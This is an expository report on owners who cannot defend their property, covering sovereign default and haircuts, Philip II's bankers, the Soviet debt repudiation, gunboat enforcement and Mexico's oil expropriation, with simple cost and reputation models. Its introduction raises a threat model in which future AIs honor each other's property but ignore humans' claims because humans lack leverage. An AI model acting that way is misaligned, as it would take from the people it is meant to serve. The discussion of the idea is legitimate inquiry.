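# Property Held by Politically Powerless Owners: When Stronger Parties Honored It and When They Took It

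## What it means to own something without the power to defend it

A politically powerless owner is a person or group that owns something but cannot defend the claim by force, by votes or through courts it controls. Such owners keep what they have only while someone stronger honors the claim. Governments and ruling groups have at times honored such claims for generations, and at other times have taken everything within months.

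Most of the evidence comes from four groups. Foreign bondholders lend to a government they cannot vote out and whose courts they do not control. Indigenous nations held land that settler governments came to want, and once they were militarily weaker, they depended on treaties that those governments interpreted. Disfavored minorities live under a government that their neighbors control and that can single them out by religion or ancestry. Resident aliens own homes, shops and savings in a country where they usually cannot vote and where a war can suddenly make them enemies.

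People who think about AI ask about these owners because some forecasts have humans living off their capital after machines have taken over all work. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel described such a future in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Zvi Mowshowitz doubted in his reply, *Dos Capital* (around the start of 2026), that human property claims would last. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason for this doubt: AIs could honor one another's property and ignore ours, since we would lack the leverage to enforce our claims.

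### Titles, owners and takers

A title is a legally recognized claim to own something, whether land, goods, money or a debt. A person can hold title to a thing without being able to use it. In *The property rights model* (2012), the economist Yoram Barzel distinguished a legal right, which the state assigns to a person, from an economic right, which is the ability to enjoy the property. Barzel and Allen later defined the economic right in *Economic Property Rights* (2023) as a person's ability, in expected terms, to exercise a choice over a commodity. Expectation matters a good deal for weak owners. Suppose a family has a flawless deed to a farm, but each year there is a one-in-ten chance that soldiers will drive the family off. The family has a complete legal right but only about a 35 percent chance of still holding the farm after ten years.

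In this report, owners are powerless if they lack force, votes and control of the courts in relation to a particular opponent, though they may be rich. A London banker in the nineteenth century could have friends in Parliament but no influence over a foreign treasury that owed him money. He might still have something the treasury wanted, such as the next loan.

The stronger party is the government or group that could take the property and withstand the consequences. Most of the protection weak owners have comes from the fact that a party able to take their property may not be better off for doing so.

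Expropriation means taking property without the owner's free consent, with or without payment. It includes forced purchases and sales that the owner signs under threat. Many expropriations are lawful. *Expropriation* (2013), published by the United Nations trade and development body, UNCTAD, describes a sovereign right of states to take property from nationals and foreigners alike, under certain conditions. An OECD paper lists the conditions for foreign investments: a public purpose, a basis in law, no discrimination, and compensation. Ordinary taxes that fall on everyone alike are not expropriation, but a special levy on one group is.

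Expropriation is total when it leaves the owner nothing and partial otherwise. Lawyers also distinguish direct from indirect takings, either of which can be total or partial. UNCTAD's *Pink Series Sequel* explains that in a direct taking, the title changes hands or officials physically seize the property. In an indirect one, the owner keeps the title, but a government measure permanently destroys the property's value or removes any meaningful control over it. An owner who still has the deed to a mine but may not work or sell it has suffered an indirect expropriation that is close to total.

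### Hume's powerless creatures

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a bleak account of ownership without power in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He wanted to show that justice, by which he meant mainly respect for property and promises, exists only because it is useful. He changed one condition of human life at a time and asked whether anyone would still need the rules of justice. If nature supplied every want without limit, nobody would bother to divide goods into mine and yours. If people cared for strangers as much as for themselves, they would not need boundary stones. After a shipwreck, survivors grab whatever will keep them afloat, whoever owns it. Hume concluded that because the rules serve no purpose in these situations, the obligation to follow them lapses.

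Hume then imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He thought the laws of humanity would bind us to give them "gentle usage", but justice would not restrain us, and they could hold no property against us. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," he wrote. His reason was that the strong would suffer no inconvenience from using a power so secure, so rules of property would be useless.

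Hume thought animals were plainly in this position. He added that the superiority of Europeans over "barbarous Indians" had "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" toward them, and to throw off every restraint of justice and even humanity. His wording suggests he thought the Europeans overestimated their superiority, and so were wrong to think themselves free of justice. Robert Sugden (2021), an economist who works in Hume's tradition, reads Hume as uncomfortable here, and notes that Hume never explained how he would show the Europeans' conduct to be unjust as well as inhumane.

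Hume also wrote that men in many nations were strong enough to deny women all property, but that women commonly broke up the alliance against them through social skill and charm. When separate societies begin to deal with each other for mutual advantage, he added, the boundaries of justice widen as the connection strengthens. On this account, the weak gain security when they acquire some hold on the strong, and can lose it if they lose that hold. *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac 2015) reports the philosopher Brian Barry's point that humans might meet a species with more advanced technology, in which case Hume's description of the weak could fit humans too.

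Thomas Reid, another Scottish philosopher, replied in 1788 that Hume, like Thomas Hobbes, had made right depend on power, and that a theory of morals with this consequence must be false. Reid also pointed out that Hume elsewhere rests justice on its usefulness to ourselves or to others. Just treatment would obviously be very useful to the creatures, yet in this passage Hume counts only its usefulness to the strong. Reid himself held that people with a mature conscience see that injustice is base before they work out its effects on society. He also held that a right to life and liberty brings with it a right to the means of life and to the products of one's labor, whether or not one can defend them.

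Reid makes a good point about the shift, and it weakens Hume's moral theory. But in the passage Hume also predicts what the strong will do, and Reid's objection doesn't refute that prediction. Reid himself accepted that a long habit of plunder can numb the conscience.

Much depends on how much protection "gentle usage" provides. Sugden defends Hume by arguing that duties of humanity can be as strict as duties of justice. A father's duty to care for his children was one example, and in eighteenth-century Britain the law required every parish to relieve its destitute at the expense of local property owners. Zagorac is less confident, because humanity in Hume's sense extends in principle to every thinking being but in practice mostly to those close by, and it leaves open how much anyone must do. It also operates only after the strong have satisfied their own interests. That last weakness seems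 the most serious for property. Parish relief shows that people will pay something to keep the poor alive, but it doesn't show that they would leave a weaker neighbor in possession of land they want for themselves.

### Six costs of taking

A rough accounting rule helps to compare cases that otherwise have little in common. A title is safe while the stronger party's gain from seizure (G) is smaller than the sum of six costs that the seizure would bring:

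G < F + D + S + R + I + M

F is the cost of force and administration. D is the loss of loans and trade that would otherwise have continued. S is sanctions by outsiders. R is the revenue or services the owner used to supply. I is insecurity among other owners, who may hide their wealth or leave after seeing one group lose its property. M is legal or moral resistance inside the stronger party, from judges, officials, clergy or voters.

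In a hypothetical example, foreign merchants keep warehouses in a port, and the goods and buildings are worth 100 to the local ruler. The merchants' home government has a navy and would blockade the port if he seized the property. Later, a civil war at home destroys that navy.

| Cost of seizure to the ruler | With the navy | Without the navy |
|---|---|---|
| Force and administration (F) | 8 | 8 |
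| Lost future dealings (D) | 25 | 25 |
| Sanctions by outsiders (S) | 30 | 0 |
| Lost revenue or services (R) | 20 | 20 |
| Insecurity among other owners (I) | 18 | 18 |
| Legal or moral resistance (M) | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 110 | 80 |

While the navy exists, the ruler would lose 110 and gain 100 by seizing the goods, so he leaves the warehouses alone. After the civil war, he would lose only 80 and come out 20 ahead. The merchants hold the same deeds and pay the same customs duties as before, but events in another country have made their title unsafe. Other changes would have had the same effect even with the navy intact. The ruler's losses would also have dropped below 100 if he had replaced the revenue he got from the merchants, or if local owners had stopped worrying that they might be next. If the goods had been worth 150, he would have gained by seizing them despite the blockade.

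A ruler may gain by taking part of the merchants' property even in years when he would lose by taking all of it. Suppose a special levy of 30 would provoke a diplomatic protest but no blockade, and his losses from imposing it would total 22. He would come out 8 ahead. Owners who are safe from total seizure can therefore still face repeated smaller losses.

Hume's creatures are the extreme case. They have no allies and nothing to withhold, so almost nothing but compassion deters their masters from taking what they own. That compassion belongs under M, as does conscience in Reid's account. One can use the rule without deciding whether Hume or Reid was right about justice, because the historical question is how much conscience restrained stronger parties and whether that was enough to protect the owners.

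The rule helps compare cases, but it has not been tested as a model. Nobody can measure moral resistance and customs revenue in the same unit, and some costs overlap. A boycott by foreign traders, for example, could count as lost dealings or as sanctions, but should be counted only once. A cost also restrains a taker only if the person who decides has to bear it. A governor who keeps the seized land while the treasury pays for the war may go ahead even if the seizure ruins his own government. Rulers also misjudge costs, and some hate a group enough to accept a loss. The worst mistake is to infer the costs from the outcome, assuming they were low whenever property was taken and high whenever it was left alone, because the rule then explains nothing. A fair use of the rule relies on what the stronger party knew, or could have known, before it acted.

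### Gaps in the evidence

Recorded cases are a poor guide to how often weak owners lose their property. A confiscation produces decrees, inventories, lawsuits and memoirs, while a government that keeps respecting a title produces very little that a historian would notice. For example, if 50 of 1,000 weak owners lose their property, and historians record 40 of those losses but only 10 of the 950 owners who kept theirs, then 80 percent of the recorded cases end in expropriation, although the true rate is 5 percent.

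Some losses are missing from the record too. Where a taker killed the owners, drove them out, or never wrote down their title, there may be nobody left to complain and no document to cite. No one has drawn a random sample of cases that would show how far these two biases offset each other. But we can compare known cases, such as the same owners before and after a protector disappeared, or two groups under one government when only one lost its property.

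Many weak owners also routinely keep their property. Children own savings accounts and inherited houses, frail pensioners keep money they could not physically stop anyone from taking out of their accounts, and small shareholders keep their shares although they can outvote nobody. In *Hume on Resentment* (1980), Annette Baier noted that children hold rights under laws they have no part in making. She thought the most charitable reading of Hume was that rules made by the strong to suit themselves might not cover the weak, and that the weak cannot depend on such rules.

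A model by Sugden shows one way such rules can come to cover people who contribute nothing. In each period, one randomly chosen worker in a group falls sick, and the others choose whether to pay into a collection. Workers keep their good standing by paying when the rule requires it, and only a sick worker in good standing receives help. If the group is likely enough to stay together, paying is in each worker's interest. The arrangement still holds when the group includes people who fall sick as often as the rest but can never pay, as long as they are always treated as in good standing. A worker who refuses to help them loses standing with everyone, so paying is still in each worker's interest.

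It holds, however, only while the people who cannot pay are a small enough share of the group. The model concerns sick pay, but the same condition probably matters for property. Other people give up almost nothing by respecting a child's savings account, whereas settlers who respected an indigenous nation's title to a whole river valley had to do without the valley.

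## Foreign bondholders: how much governments repaid and why they repaid at all

Someone who buys a foreign government's bond hands over money in return for a promise of interest and repayment. If a company breaks such a promise, its creditors can go to court and force a sale of its assets. Against a government they can do much less. *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) reviews a lender's options. He can sue in the borrower's own courts, but they may refuse the case. Courts in his own country may also refuse it under sovereign immunity, the doctrine that states are equals and do not judge one another. If he wins, he still has to find property of the borrower that he can reach. He can also ask his own government for warships or an embargo, but taxpayers who own no bonds would bear the cost, and governments seldom agreed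 to send troops even before 1929. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default*, a survey of the field, describes how the law has moved away from absolute immunity in recent decades. Even so, most of what a government owns lies inside its own borders.

In law, then, these lenders are close to Hume's powerless creatures, who kept their possessions only by permission. Yet investors have bought foreign bonds for centuries, and most governments that defaulted on them eventually paid something.

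### What lenders recovered

A government that stops paying rarely walks away for good. After some months or years it usually negotiates a restructuring, in which lenders exchange their old debt for new debt on worse terms. The haircut is the share of present value they lose in the exchange:

haircut = 1 − (present value of the new debt ÷ present value of the old debt)

Suppose a government owes bondholders 100 today and cannot pay. They accept a new bond that pays 4 a year for ten years and then the full 100. The face value is unchanged, but money that arrives in ten years is worth less than money today. If investors demand a return of 10 percent a year, the new bond is worth about 63, and the bondholders' loss, called the haircut, is 37 percent. If investors demand only 6 percent, it is worth about 85 and the haircut is 15 percent. *Sovereign Haircuts* (Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues,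 2024) discounts both the old and the new debt at the new debt's yield at the time of the exchange.

The data cover 327 restructurings of debt that governments owed to private foreign lenders between 1815 and 2023. They span 205 default spells, because a government may need several deals to end one default. Brazil made six during a 13-year default, with haircuts, or losses to lenders, that ranged from minus 9 percent (a small gain) to 29 percent. Someone who held a share of all the debt throughout lost 46.6 percent, because losses compound over successive deals. For example, haircuts of 20 and then 30 percent on the whole debt leave 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of its value, a total loss of 44 percent.

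| | Number | Average haircut | Median | Middle half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single restructurings | 327 | 42% | 38% | 18% to 65% |
| Whole default spells | 205 | 46% | 42% | 17% to 79% |

In 52 percent of the restructurings, the government postponed payments but left the face value alone, as in the example. Ten of the 327, about 3 percent, were complete repudiations. The average loss per spell stayed at 46 or 47 percent across the bonds of 1815 to 1970, the bank loans of 1970 to 1997 and the bonds since then.

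Nine of the ten repudiations came with a revolution, a foreign intervention or annexation, or the breakup of an empire. (The exception was the Dominican Republic in 1872, where parliament rejected a restructuring agreement and declared the debts illegitimate.) Those who refused to pay were often enemies of those who had borrowed. After foreign intervention restored Ferdinand VII of Spain as absolute monarch in 1823, his government repudiated the debts of the liberals who had ruled before. Mexico's republicans did the same with the debts of Maximilian, the emperor France had installed. Castro and Mao repudiated the foreign debts of the governments they overthrew.

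Even when governments did not repudiate their debts, lenders lost more during political upheaval. The average haircut was around 60 percent in defaults that overlapped with a major war, a revolution or the breakup of a state, and around 40 percent in other defaults. Ruined economies probably explain part of that difference, since haircuts were also larger after deep recessions. Haircuts averaged 55 percent when governments defaulted on their first foreign borrowing, against 40 percent for others, but that gap disappeared when Graf von Luckner and colleagues allowed for income, debt, upheaval and the length of the default.

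These figures cover only debts that went bad, so they exaggerate the danger of lending in general. In *Sovereign Bonds since Waterloo*, Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch (2019) tracked about 1,400 bonds of 91 countries, traded in London and New York, month by month from 1815 to 2016. After subtracting every missed payment and haircut they could trace, they found that a portfolio of all the bonds earned 6.8 percent a year after inflation, about 4 percentage points more than British or American government bonds.

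The reason is that governments with doubtful credit had to promise high interest. If a bond has a 5 percent chance each year of a default that costs 45 percent of its value, the lender loses a little over 2 percent a year on average and needs roughly that much extra interest to break even. The 4 points in the study are net of such losses. Lindert and Morton had earlier calculated a premium of only 0.4 points for ten countries between 1850 and 1983, although Meyer and colleagues point out that most of the bonds in that sample were municipal, regional or corporate.

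Unlike many powerless owners, bondholders could therefore choose whether to become owners and could charge in advance for the risk of expropriation. People who already live on land that a stronger party wants can do neither. This advantage was greatest for investors who spread their money widely. A good average return over two centuries did not help a family whose savings were in tsarist bonds.

### Repaying in order to borrow again

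Eaton and Gersovitz proposed that governments repay because they expect to need credit again. High interest can compensate lenders for some defaults, but it cannot explain why governments repay, since a government that intends to default does not care what rate it promises.

A country whose harvest sometimes fails may borrow in bad years to keep people fed and repay in good years. It could spend more in a good year by refusing to repay, but lenders would then turn it away at the next crop failure. The government repays as long as future access to credit is worth more to it than the money it owes. Lenders who understand this limit how much they lend.

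A simplified version of the argument shows where that ceiling lies. Let b be the yearly benefit of access to credit, as a share of GDP, and let d be the discount factor, the value the government places today on a benefit of 1 that arrives next year. A government that defaults today loses b in every later year. The total loss, seen from today, is

bd + bd² + bd³ + … = b × d/(1 − d)

and the government repays any debt no larger than this. If b is 2 percent of GDP and d is 0.95, the ceiling is 38 percent of GDP. If d is only 0.8, the ceiling falls to 8 percent, because distant benefits now count for little.

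Insecurity can have the same effect as impatience. If a ruler with a discount factor of 0.95 has a 16 percent chance of losing power each year, and does not care what happens to the country afterwards, he acts as though the factor were about 0.8. So lenders have reason to worry about coups even in a country that can easily afford its debts.

The government must also expect bad years. Eaton and Gersovitz observed that a country which plans to borrow for a while and then never again has every reason to default once it has to pay back more than it receives. Fast growth can make a country a worse risk for the same reason. A country with an unstable income has more to lose from being shut out of borrowing, although a run of bad years may also make default more tempting.

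The ceiling can help explain why most defaults are partial. Suppose a recession cuts the ceiling to 38 percent of GDP when the government owes 60 percent. Lenders who insist on full repayment get nothing, so they do better to settle for 38 and lose about 37 percent of what they are owed. Lenders may also make allowances for bad luck. *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, by Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck (1988), treats default in visibly bad times as an implicit part of the loan agreement. In their model, lenders distinguish an excusable default from an unjustified repudiation.

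Lenders have lent to defaulters again, although the simplified formula assumes they exclude them forever. Argentina sold bonds abroad in 2016, months after it emerged from its seventh default. Exclusion seems to last until the government reaches a settlement, which makes it a milder threat than the formula implies.

### Saving abroad instead

Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, argued that a reputation for repayment cannot by itself support lending to small countries. Their proof is general, but an example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. In the example, a country alternates between good and bad years, and the interest rate is 5 percent.

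1. The government borrows 100 in each bad year and repays 105 in the good year that follows.
2. In one good year it refuses to repay and keeps the 105. Nobody will lend to it again.
3. It deposits 95.24 in a foreign bank. With interest, this grows to 100 by the next bad year, and the government spends as much as if it had borrowed.
4. In the next good year it has no debt to repay. It makes the same deposit again and keeps the remaining 9.76 that would have gone to lenders.
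5. It now has just as much to spend in every bad year and 9.76 more in every good year, so it gains by defaulting.
6. Lenders foresee this and never make the first loan.

A government that defaults can insure against unpredictable crop failures by buying coverage abroad with the money it no longer pays its creditors. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, their other 1989 article, Bulow and Rogoff asked why anyone except the angry creditor banks would turn down a government that pays cash up front. They concluded that lending has to depend on direct sanctions, such as interference with the defaulter's trade.

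Eaton and Gersovitz had noticed part of this problem. They thought creditors might seize a defaulter's deposits abroad, leaving it with assets like gold that earn no interest. But in the example, even storing gold in the treasury is better for the government than repaying, because it sets aside 100 instead of paying lenders 105. Gold works badly when bad years are unpredictable, because several in a row can use it all up, so the defaulter then needs someone else who will promise to help.

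Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, replied that if no court can make a government repay a foreign bank, perhaps no court can make a foreign bank or insurer pay a government either. They modeled a world in which nobody can force anyone to pay, and showed that lending can still survive if the parties are patient enough.

In Kletzer and Wright's model, a borrower who fails to pay gets no new money until she makes a payment large enough to give her existing lenders the gain from renewed dealings. The threat is credible because these lenders have no reason to give in sooner. A rival lender might try to deal with her during the moratorium, but the existing lenders can then offer her terms that make it worthwhile to cheat the rival. The rival expects this and stays away. Kletzer and Wright call this arrangement "cheat the cheater".

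Their result relies on the strong assumption that the borrower cannot store goods at home. It also fits a world without reliable courts better than modern London or New York, where a government can trust a large bank to return a deposit. But creditors can sometimes reach money held in such places, as in late 1979, when banks seized Iranian balances and set them off against Iran's debts.

The evidence favors reputation more than Bulow and Rogoff's argument would suggest. The political scientist Michael Tomz tested a reputational theory on three centuries of foreign lending. He found that direct sanctions were rare, that investors' handbooks concentrated on borrowers' payment records, and that governments that kept paying in the 1930s worried mainly about future credit. Eberhardt's *At Least Four Theories for Sovereign Default*, which uses data on developing and emerging economies from 1970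 to 2015, found large effects of reputation and of spillovers from other countries, and less convincing evidence for punishment. The rarity of sanctions proves little by itself, because a creditor never has to carry out a threat that works. The handbooks and the governments' worries are better evidence, since both could have centered on gunboats or embargoes instead.

### Philip II and the bankers of Genoa

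Philip II of Spain, who reigned from 1556 to 1598, stopped payments to his lenders four times, yet bankers kept lending to him. They had no court or army that could force him to repay. In *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, Drelichman and Voth studied 438 loan contracts between the king and his bankers from 1566 to 1600 to find out why the lending continued.

Philip needed credit badly. His kingdom of Castile was at peace for a total of six months in his 42-year reign, and the military took about 60 percent of spending. His income was erratic, because silver from the Americas could supply 40 percent of revenue in one year and almost nothing in another. An assembly of Castilian cities had to approve new long-term bonds, and this was slow. So when an army needed money quickly, the king depended on short-term loans, about two-thirds of them from Genoese bankers.

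In 1575 Philip II of Spain suspended payments on 12.3 million ducats of bankers' loans, almost twice his annual revenue. The Genoese stopped lending. During the negotiations, royal officials offered individual bankers better treatment of their old claims in exchange for new money, but never closed such a deal. In a general settlement in 1577, the king agreed to repay an average of 62 percent in long-term bonds backed by new taxes, and the bankers lent him another 4.2 million ducats. After his default of 1596, again in a period of weak revenue and costly war, the bankers lost an average of only 20 percent.

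The bankers' contracts made it dangerous for one of them to betray the rest. Families often lent together, used one another's bonds as collateral and collected debts for one another. In 1569, for example, Lucián Centurión and Agustín Spinola lent Philip 80,000 ducats, and half of the repayment was to come through six other Genoese bankers. If the Spinola family had made a separate deal with Philip, the other bankers could have kept money meant for it. The network included 27 of the 63 families that lent to Philip, and those 27 provided 72 percent of the money.

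The Fuggers, a German banking family outside the network, could have broken the moratorium. The king had exempted them from the suspension, and their agent in Spain proposed a loan for the troops in the Low Countries. In September 1576, Hans Fugger wrote to his brother Marx that the agent had to be stopped. He feared that the Spaniards would keep demanding more and, at the first refusal, would "throw us into the decree" along with the Genoese. The family made no new loan until 1580. Hans Fugger's fear resembles the newcomer's in Kletzer and Wright's model. But the evidence for it is only one letter, and Drelichman and Voth admit that they do not know what the Genoese were thinking.

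The Genoese also refused to transfer the king's money to his army in Flanders, but this sanction failed. Drelichman and Voth found that German and Spanish bankers, including the Fuggers, moved 2.1 million ducats there during the two years of the suspension, and the crown shipped another 400,000 itself. The total, about 1.25 million a year, was slightly more than the average before the default. The economist James Conklin had earlier argued that the refusal to transfer caused the mutiny of 1576 and so forced Philip to settle, but the army mutinied even though money was still arriving, during a crisis of authority after the governor's death. The refusal to lend therefore looks more important than the refusal to transfer.

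It is unclear how much even that mattered. A steep tax increase had raised sales-tax revenue from 1.1 million ducats in 1575 to 3.2 million in 1576, so by 1577 the king could afford to settle. He also borrowed little in the years after the settlement, apart from the loan that came with it. But the extra revenue explains only how he could pay. He had a reason to pay because the next war might coincide with a bad year for silver, and no other group of bankers could lend as much. In the accounting rule for seizures, D, the loss of future dealings, protected the Genoese. D was high because the lenders refused as a group. The king would have had much less to lose if he could have replaced them one at a time.

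### The Soviet repudiation

In a 1905 manifesto, more than a decade before they took power, Russia's revolutionaries warned that they would not allow repayment of loans the tsar's government had raised while at war with its own people. International Viewpoint's *Russia Origin and consequences of the debt repudiation of February 10 1918* reproduces part of the manifesto. A few months later, French investors took up a new Russian loan, betting that the tsar would win or that any successor would need their money as much as he did.

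According to the left-wing magazine Against the Current (2018), Russia's public debt was about half of GDP in 1913, before it borrowed for the First World War. The Bolsheviks suspended foreign payments in January 1918 and in February repudiated all the debts of the tsar and of the Provisional Government that had replaced him. They also decided to confiscate the property of foreign capitalists. Graf von Luckner and colleagues put the repudiated foreign debt at almost $24 billion in 2020 prices, the largest of the ten repudiations for which they give an amount.

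*Russian loans never die* (Toussaint, 2017) reports that 1.6 million people in France declared holdings of Russian bonds in a 1919 government survey. They were numerous enough to influence their own government, but not Moscow. The Bolsheviks intended to build an economy without foreign capitalists, and France was intervening against them in the Russian civil war. They were also fighting to survive, so benefits ten years away counted for little. If b was half a percent of GDP and d was 0.8, which are invented but plausible numbers, Russia would willingly repay at most 2 percent of GDP. Foreigners held only part of the public debt, but their share was far larger than that. Repudiation was also a political aim in itself for the Bolsheviks, who believed the loans had kept the tsar in power.

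Refusing to lend put little pressure on people who had already decided to do without the lenders. French and Soviet governments discussed the tsarist bonds for decades, and investors kept trading them into the 1990s. In 1986 the Soviet Union settled with British creditors for a small part of the debt.

French holders had to wait until the Soviet Union was gone. By the mid-1990s Russia wanted foreign capital, and the old debt was an obstacle. Under an agreement that France moved to ratify in 1997, Russia promised to pay $400 million within three years. The Moscow Times' *France Moves to Settle Tsarist Debts* reports that France had claimed some $30 billion, so the payment was little more than 1 percent of the claim. In return, Russia could issue bonds in France again. The deal also allowed it to join the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, through which it could pursue billions of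 dollars that developing countries owed it.

This roughly fits the reputation theory. A government with no use for foreign credit paid nothing, and a later one that wanted credit paid to regain access to it. But it paid very little, and the French and Russian governments had bargained over much more than the bonds. Russia dropped its claims to imperial gold that had ended up in France, and its demand for compensation for the French intervention. The French government had traded away most of its bondholders' claim as part of this wider settlement.

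Some holders refused to accept this and sued Russia. They included owners of bonds that the tsar's government had issued to refinance its debts from the war with Japan and to build a railroad to Donetsk. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Dismissal of Suit Brought Against the Russian Federation by French Holders*, an account by Russia's own lawyers, a court dismissed their claims on November 4, 2015, almost a century after the repudiation, because Russia had sovereign immunity.

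## Outside enforcers: gunboats, debt commissions and foreign courts

Owners who cannot defend a title themselves often look for someone stronger to do it. The French holders of tsarist bonds turned to their own government, which bargained away most of their claim, and some then tried the courts. Before 1914 the enforcer could be a foreign ministry with warships, but since the 1970s it has more often been a judge in New York or a panel of arbitrators.

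### Diplomatic protection and the case against it

A government exercises diplomatic protection when it takes up its citizen's claim against another state. The citizen normally has to try the other state's courts first. In international law the claim then belongs to the government, which may press it, settle it cheaply or drop it, whatever the citizen wants. This is how France could trade away its bondholders' claims without their consent.

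Latin American lawyers objected that such protection gave foreigners privileges that local people lacked. The Argentine jurist Carlos Calvo argued in 1868 that foreigners who do business in a country should get the same treatment as its citizens and no better, and that they should take their disputes to its courts without involving their home governments. Several states later wrote this rule, the Calvo doctrine, into their contracts with foreign companies. The rule is fair where the courts are fair, but it leaves a foreign owner dependent on judges who may be controlled by the government that took the property.

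In December 1902, while European warships were blockading Venezuela, Argentina's foreign minister, Luis María Drago, made the narrower argument that a state's public debt can never justify armed intervention or the occupation of its territory. He pointed out that lenders weigh a government's credit before they lend and set their terms accordingly. In 1907 a conference at The Hague adopted a weaker version of the Drago doctrine that still allowed force if the debtor refused arbitration or ignored the result.

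### Creditors who collected the taxes

British investors formed the Corporation of Foreign Bondholders in 1868. It published figures on borrowers' debts and revenues, organized committees to negotiate with defaulters, and worked with associations in Paris and Berlin to stop defaulters from borrowing elsewhere. It also sometimes asked the British government to step in. *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2005) points out that this suggests private pressure was not always enough. The government often refused. In the 1860s even the House of Baring, the world's largest broker of trade credit, could not persuade it to make Guatemala pay.

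The Ottoman Empire's creditors got much more. In 1881, after years of default, the Ottoman government handed them several of its revenues, including taxes on salt, tobacco and silk. A new body, the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, collected the money and used it to pay the debt. A council of bondholders' representatives ran it with the support of European governments. The sultan issued the arrangement as an ordinary decree, although he had in effect negotiated it with foreigners.

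Egypt's foreign debt quadrupled in less than twenty years before the government defaulted in 1876. Britain occupied the country in 1882, after rioters in Alexandria killed Europeans, and arranged a debt settlement the next year. British officials took control of taxes and spending, and in about a decade the debt fell from ten times annual tax revenue to five times. William Gladstone, the prime minister, had invested heavily in Egyptian bonds himself, but Britain also wanted to secure the Suez Canal, its route to India, so it is hard to say how much the bonds influenced the decision to occupy.

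During a civil war that began in 1898, Venezuela stopped paying its debts and foreigners lost a good deal of property. President Cipriano Castro would not answer their claims. In December 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded two of his ports and seized customhouses, and German ships later shelled a fort. Castro gave way in February 1903 and agreed to arbitration. The tribunal at The Hague then rewarded the use of force by ruling that the three blockading powers should be paid before the United States and other countries that had not used it.

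Theodore Roosevelt did not want European fleets in the Caribbean, so in 1904 he announced that the United States would itself intervene if governments in the region failed to keep order and pay their debts, a policy known as the Roosevelt Corollary. *Empire, Public Goods, and the Roosevelt Corollary* (Mitchener and Weidenmier 2004) reports that the average price of these governments' bonds rose by 74 percent in the following year.

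### Did force make governments pay?

Mitchener and Weidenmier use the word "supersanctions" for cases in which foreign powers answered a default with military pressure or took control of the debtor's finances. Among 43 defaults by 25 countries between 1870 and 1913, they counted 12 supersanctions, or 28 percent. In six more cases, private creditors took over assets such as railways or public land. These takeovers worked less well, and three of the six countries defaulted again within a decade.

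To measure the effect of supersanctions, Mitchener and Weidenmier asked what chance of default investors must have had in mind when they bought a new bond. Let R be the return the bond promised, B the return on safe British government bonds, and p the yearly chance of a default that wipes out the principal. Investors who only care about the average outcome will buy if

R(1 − p) − 100p ≥ B

If safe bonds pay 3 percent and a risky government has to promise 9, the implied chance of default, p, is about 5.5 percent. If the government later has to promise only 5 percent, p falls to about 1.9 percent, a drop of roughly two-thirds. The actual drop, averaged over the five countries with usable prices, was 63 percent. In Nicaragua, which borrowed after a war, the implied risk rose. For bonds already on the market, the extra yield that investors demanded over British bonds fell by about 8 percentage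 points. The sanctioned countries were in default 47 percent of the time before foreign powers stepped in, and almost none of the time afterwards. Only Egypt, Greece and Turkey, which lost control of their finances for 15 years or more, went on to borrow large new sums in London.

Mitchener and Weidenmier acknowledge that they lack a true counterfactual. This is a serious gap because foreign powers stepped in when a country's credit was at its worst, and bond prices might have recovered after any settlement. Flandreau and Zumer, whose estimates they quote, found that a default added about 5 percentage points to a government's borrowing costs, but that only 0.9 points of this remained a year after a settlement. So a good part of the improvement may have come from settling, whether or not foreign powers used force.

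Tomz reports in *The Puzzle of Cooperation in International Debt* (2007) that direct sanctions, including military threats, were rare. He argues that even the blockade of Venezuela was mainly about injuries to foreigners and their property, and that the unpaid bonds were secondary. He observes that investors lent to countries that their own governments had no hope of coercing, and that borrowers repaid militarily strong creditors no more reliably than weak ones.

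The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Mitchener and Weidenmier accept that creditor governments usually intervened where they had strategic or military interests, and Tomz can accept that bondholders gained when warships arrived for other reasons. They still disagree about whether default itself made intervention more likely. Settling that would require comparing defaulters with countries that were equally weak and equally important strategically but had kept paying. Suppose foreign powers intervened in 28 of 100 defaulters and in 25 of 100 such payers. Default would then explain only 3 of the 28 interventions, which a study of defaulters alone could not show. Cabinet papers written before the ships sailed would also help, because governments had reasons to make their motives look better afterwards.

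Tomz's comparison of strong and weak creditors comes closer to this test, and it suggests that fear of force was not the usual reason for repaying. Weidenmier himself found that sanctions could support only limited borrowing. The Confederacy issued cotton bonds in England largely to settle with arms suppliers who had cut off its trade credit, and it kept paying bondholders until weeks before its capital fell. But the bonds covered less than 2 percent of Confederate spending, according to Weidenmier (2004), *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment*.

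### Mexico takes the oil fields

Companies that own wells or mines abroad have more to fear than bondholders, because the host government can seize the asset and run it. In *The Empire Trap* (2013), the economic historian Noel Maurer describes how American investors repeatedly drew the US government into defending them. A few companies with much at stake lobbied hard, while the costs of intervention fell on taxpayers who hardly noticed. Each rescue also led the next investor to expect one. Maurer calls this a trap because presidents who wanted to stop intervening found it difficult.

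In March 1938, President Lázaro Cárdenas of Mexico expropriated foreign oil companies after they defied a court ruling in a wage dispute. Franklin Roosevelt had promised Latin America that he would not intervene by force, and with war approaching he wanted Mexico as a friend. His government accepted Mexico's right to take the oil fields but insisted that it pay for them. The US Treasury suspended an arrangement for buying Mexican silver, and the companies organized a boycott of Mexican oil, so Mexico sold oil to Germany and Italy instead.

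Sinclair, one of the American companies, settled on its own in 1940 for $8.5 million. In 1942, experts appointed by the two governments valued the remaining American claims at about $24 million, far below what the companies had asked. The payment was part of a wider bargain in which the United States lent Mexico money and resumed buying its silver. British owners did not get a settlement until 1947.

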